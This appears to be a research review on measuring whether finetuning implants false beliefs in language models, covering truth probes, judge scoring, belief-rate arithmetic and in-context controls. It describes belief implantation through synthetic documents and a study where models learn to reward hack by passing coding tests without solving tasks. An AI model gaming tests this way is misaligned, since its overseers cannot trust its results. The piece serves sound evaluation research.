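Recall and consequences, each tested under calm and hostile questioning, give four measures, and a method can do well on one but poorly on another. The steering method MEGA almost never gave way when challenged, but it did poorly on RippleEdits' compositionality questions with Llama 2. Constantly steering a model towards one answer can evidently make it keep that answer when doubted without helping it reason from that answer. The wording of the challenge matters too, since ROME and MEMIT edits to newer models held up well in Huang and colleagues' ten-turn disputes.

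### What the truth probes detect

A model could learn to act as though cakes bake at 450°F while still representing the claim as false. To test for this, Slocum and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activity at one layer of Llama, using 200 unrelated true and false statements. They then applied the probes to answers to multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts. A fact passed if the probe classed the false answer as true and the true answer as false. In the cake example, the probe had to class 450°F as true and 350°F as false.

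Facts implanted through synthetic documents mostly passed this test, except for the most egregious ones. Facts given in system prompts also mostly passed, but models readily abandoned them when challenged. Passing is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief, since a few paragraphs in the prompt can produce the same result.

In a harder test, researchers checked whether any single direction in the model's internal activity separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 topics that they had not implanted. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. The probes identified most of the false facts. When synthetic documents had implanted the facts, however, the probes missed all the false ones about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

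A probe that detects an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. One probe had learned features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and others that respond to things being normal or conventional. The synthetic documents often describe the implanted fact as surprising, so the probe may partly have detected their style. Including true implanted facts reduces this problem but may not remove it.

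Training on false facts can also blur the distinction that probes rely on: *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that truth becomes less linearly separable afterwards. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Ananya Sutradhar and Fabien Roger asked models whether various entities, including Hogwarts, were real or fictional. Models finetuned on documents about a single false fact became worse at telling the two apart. This is a failure of discriminant validity. If a model has become more willing to treat anything as real, its acceptance of one implanted fact is weaker evidence about that fact. However, the same study's measure of how strongly a model marks a claim as false did single out the implanted fact, so a general blur can't explain everything.

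### Consequences that the documents state

The detailed descriptions that settle ambiguous questions also contain answers to test items. One false fact is that traders unconsciously favour prices at ratios from the Fibonacci sequence. According to its description, high-frequency trading firms now build this tendency into their algorithms. One downstream task is to improve a high-frequency trading algorithm, given that traders cluster their orders at certain levels. A model that recommends using the Fibonacci tendency may only be repeating the description.

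Slocum and colleagues do not report removing documents that overlap with the tests. Some of the 40,000 documents about cakes probably discuss oven design, bakery safety and equipment costs, so the model could have learned each consequence as a separate fact instead of inferring it from the implanted one. A stronger test would exclude one consequence from all the documents and then ask the model about it.

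Another weakness of the Fermi estimates is that a model can mention the implanted fact without it visibly changing the result. One printed example asks how much tuition revenue graduate programmes in psychology and finance bring in. The prompted model mentioned the Fibonacci tendency and estimated $23 million, while the AlphaEdit model, which the researchers label as not using the implanted fact, estimated $23.4 million. A judge that looks for mentions of the implanted fact could count the prompted model's answer as belief.

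The judging is also a concern because Claude models wrote the prompts and most of the documents, argued in the debates and judged the answers. The researchers' instructions ask the judge to be cautious, and on downstream tasks to call an answer ambiguous when in doubt. But ambiguous answers then drop out of the score. If $F$ answers fit the false fact and $T$ fit the truth, the reported rate is

$$\text{Belief rate} = \frac{F}{F+T}$$

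Suppose that 30 answers out of 100 fit the false fact, 10 fit the truth and 60 are ambiguous. The reported rate is 75% because it excludes the ambiguous answers, although the model clearly used the implanted fact in only 30% of all answers. The exclusion matters less for causal implications, where the judge is generally told to count an answer that doesn't mention the false fact as belief in the truth.

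*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the methods for checking whether finetuning has implanted a belief are essentially the methods for checking whether an ordinary model has one. There is no independent standard for validating these methods, so the best available comparison is to run the same tests on facts the model learned in pre-training.

### Equal direct answers, unequal consequences

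The comparison with AlphaEdit doesn't resolve the confound on its own, because AlphaEdit also did poorly on direct questions. It is designed for short subjects and objects, and the researchers had trouble fitting a complicated story into that form. The edited model may have failed some questions about consequences simply because the edit never implanted the fact.

A better comparison comes from an appendix, where Slocum and colleagues varied the diversity of the documents but kept their number at 40,000. In the least diverse set, every document paraphrased the same description. Models trained on this set answered direct questions about as well as models trained on diverse documents, but did much worse on tests of whether the fact had spread to related matters. Direct questions therefore couldn't show whether a model had learned the fact narrowly or could use it widely. The model's abilities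 can't explain the difference, since the same model did better with other documents. The comparison doesn't show how the wider use came about, because diverse documents also mention more of the fact's consequences.

The training text seems to matter more than the rank of the weight update. Synthetic documents still implanted strong beliefs through a rank-one LoRA when training lasted ten passes instead of one. In Hase and colleagues' synthetic world, a rank-one update trained only on the recall prompt barely changed the model's predictions about the fact's consequences. The models and tests differ greatly between the two experiments, which limits the comparison.

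The framing of the text also matters. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on conversations that treated a false story as true, with a system prompt saying that the story was false but that the model must pretend otherwise. Once they removed the instruction, the model no longer gave the false answers. It had learned to pretend when instructed, even though the conversations supported the false fact.

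Implausible facts are also harder to implant. Across the 24 facts, the probability that the unedited model gave to the false answers explained nearly 60% of the variation in success on most measures. A poor result for an egregious fact may therefore reflect how strongly the rest of the model's knowledge contradicts it, just as a person would find a new law of gravity harder to accept than a new golf story.

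### Follow-ups from 2026

Sutradhar and Roger tried to get the effects of synthetic documents without retraining for every fact. They trained Qwen3 8B on documents about many false facts, putting each document's fact in a tag in the prompt, and then placed new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on a new fact without citing the prompt 86% of the time after training on 10,000 facts, compared with 65% after 100 facts and 9% for the original model. On causal implications and Fermi estimates, it came close to models finetuned separately on each fact, except for events after its knowledge cutoff. It gave up the fact more often than those models when challenged, which is further evidence that a model can use a fact without defending it.

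Their scoring is harsher on prompts than Slocum and colleagues' scoring. It counts an answer as a failure if the answer uses the fact but names the prompt as its source, so the original model scored near zero on the tests of use. This rule helps identify role-play, but people often say where they learned something they believe.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested whether an implanted belief affects what a model learns later. Models can learn to reward hack, for example by passing a coding task's tests without solving the task, and may then start to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that such hacks are acceptable can prevent the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect by first training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments.

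The model endorsed this view on tests adapted from *Believe It or Not*, including under debate and adversarial prompts. But after it learned to reward hack, its misalignment scores in separate runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Stating the same view in the prompt during training kept misalignment low. The prompt therefore worked better than the documents on this measure, although the documents had worked better under challenge.

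Jose and Stastny also trained a model on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical stances. When the model later learned to reward hack, it adopted those stances. They conclude that synthetic documents can steer later learning by adding a new association but struggle to override an old one. Both sets of documents appeared to work on the behavioural tests, so the tests did not predict which set would steer later learning as intended. But whether reward hacking is acceptable is partly a value judgement, and people don't always act on views they sincerely hold, so the result is better evidence about the limits of the tests than about whether a model believes that cakes bake at 450°F.

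### When a fact in the prompt doesn't help

In-context edits are a useful control for weight edits only if the model can use a fact in its prompt. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, found that some models often can't. They wrote 1,500 multi-step questions about Wikidata facts, programming and mathematics, and tested each model on the individual facts each question requires. They then added to the prompt the facts that the model didn't know. The table gives the percentage of questions that models answered correctly with reasoning that included every required fact, before and after this addition.

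| Model | Wikidata | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 12.5 → 13.1 | 18.7 → 18.1 | 34.8 → 33.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.5 → 83.6 | 17.4 → 18.3 | 48.3 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.3 → 77.7 | 27.2 → 27.8 | 68.8 → 70.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 22.9 → 70.8 | 35.9 → 36.8 | 79.3 → 86.4 |

Feng and colleagues emphasize that supplying correct facts can make reasoning worse, but the drops in this table are within the margins of error, and larger drops came from methods that also changed how the model worked. When Qwen3 1.7B reasoned at length with the facts in its prompt, its mathematics score on this measure fell from 48.3% to 7.1%, while its share of correct final answers rose from 58.6% to 75.6%. The drop therefore came from the measure's requirement about the model's reasoning.

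Irrelevant facts lowered scores more. When the prompt contained the missing facts for all 500 Wikidata questions, Qwen3 1.7B scored 22.2%, far below 83.6% but above the 4.5% it scored without any facts. Qwen3 4B with extended reasoning fell to 3.5%, below the 7.7% it had scored with neither added facts nor extended reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini stayed at 70.8%.

The control therefore has to use the same model and the same kind of question as the edit. If a weight edit to Llama 3.2 11B failed on these Wikidata questions, the failure would be weak evidence against the edit, because the model barely benefited from facts in its prompt. The same failure in Qwen3 1.7B would be much stronger evidence against the edit.
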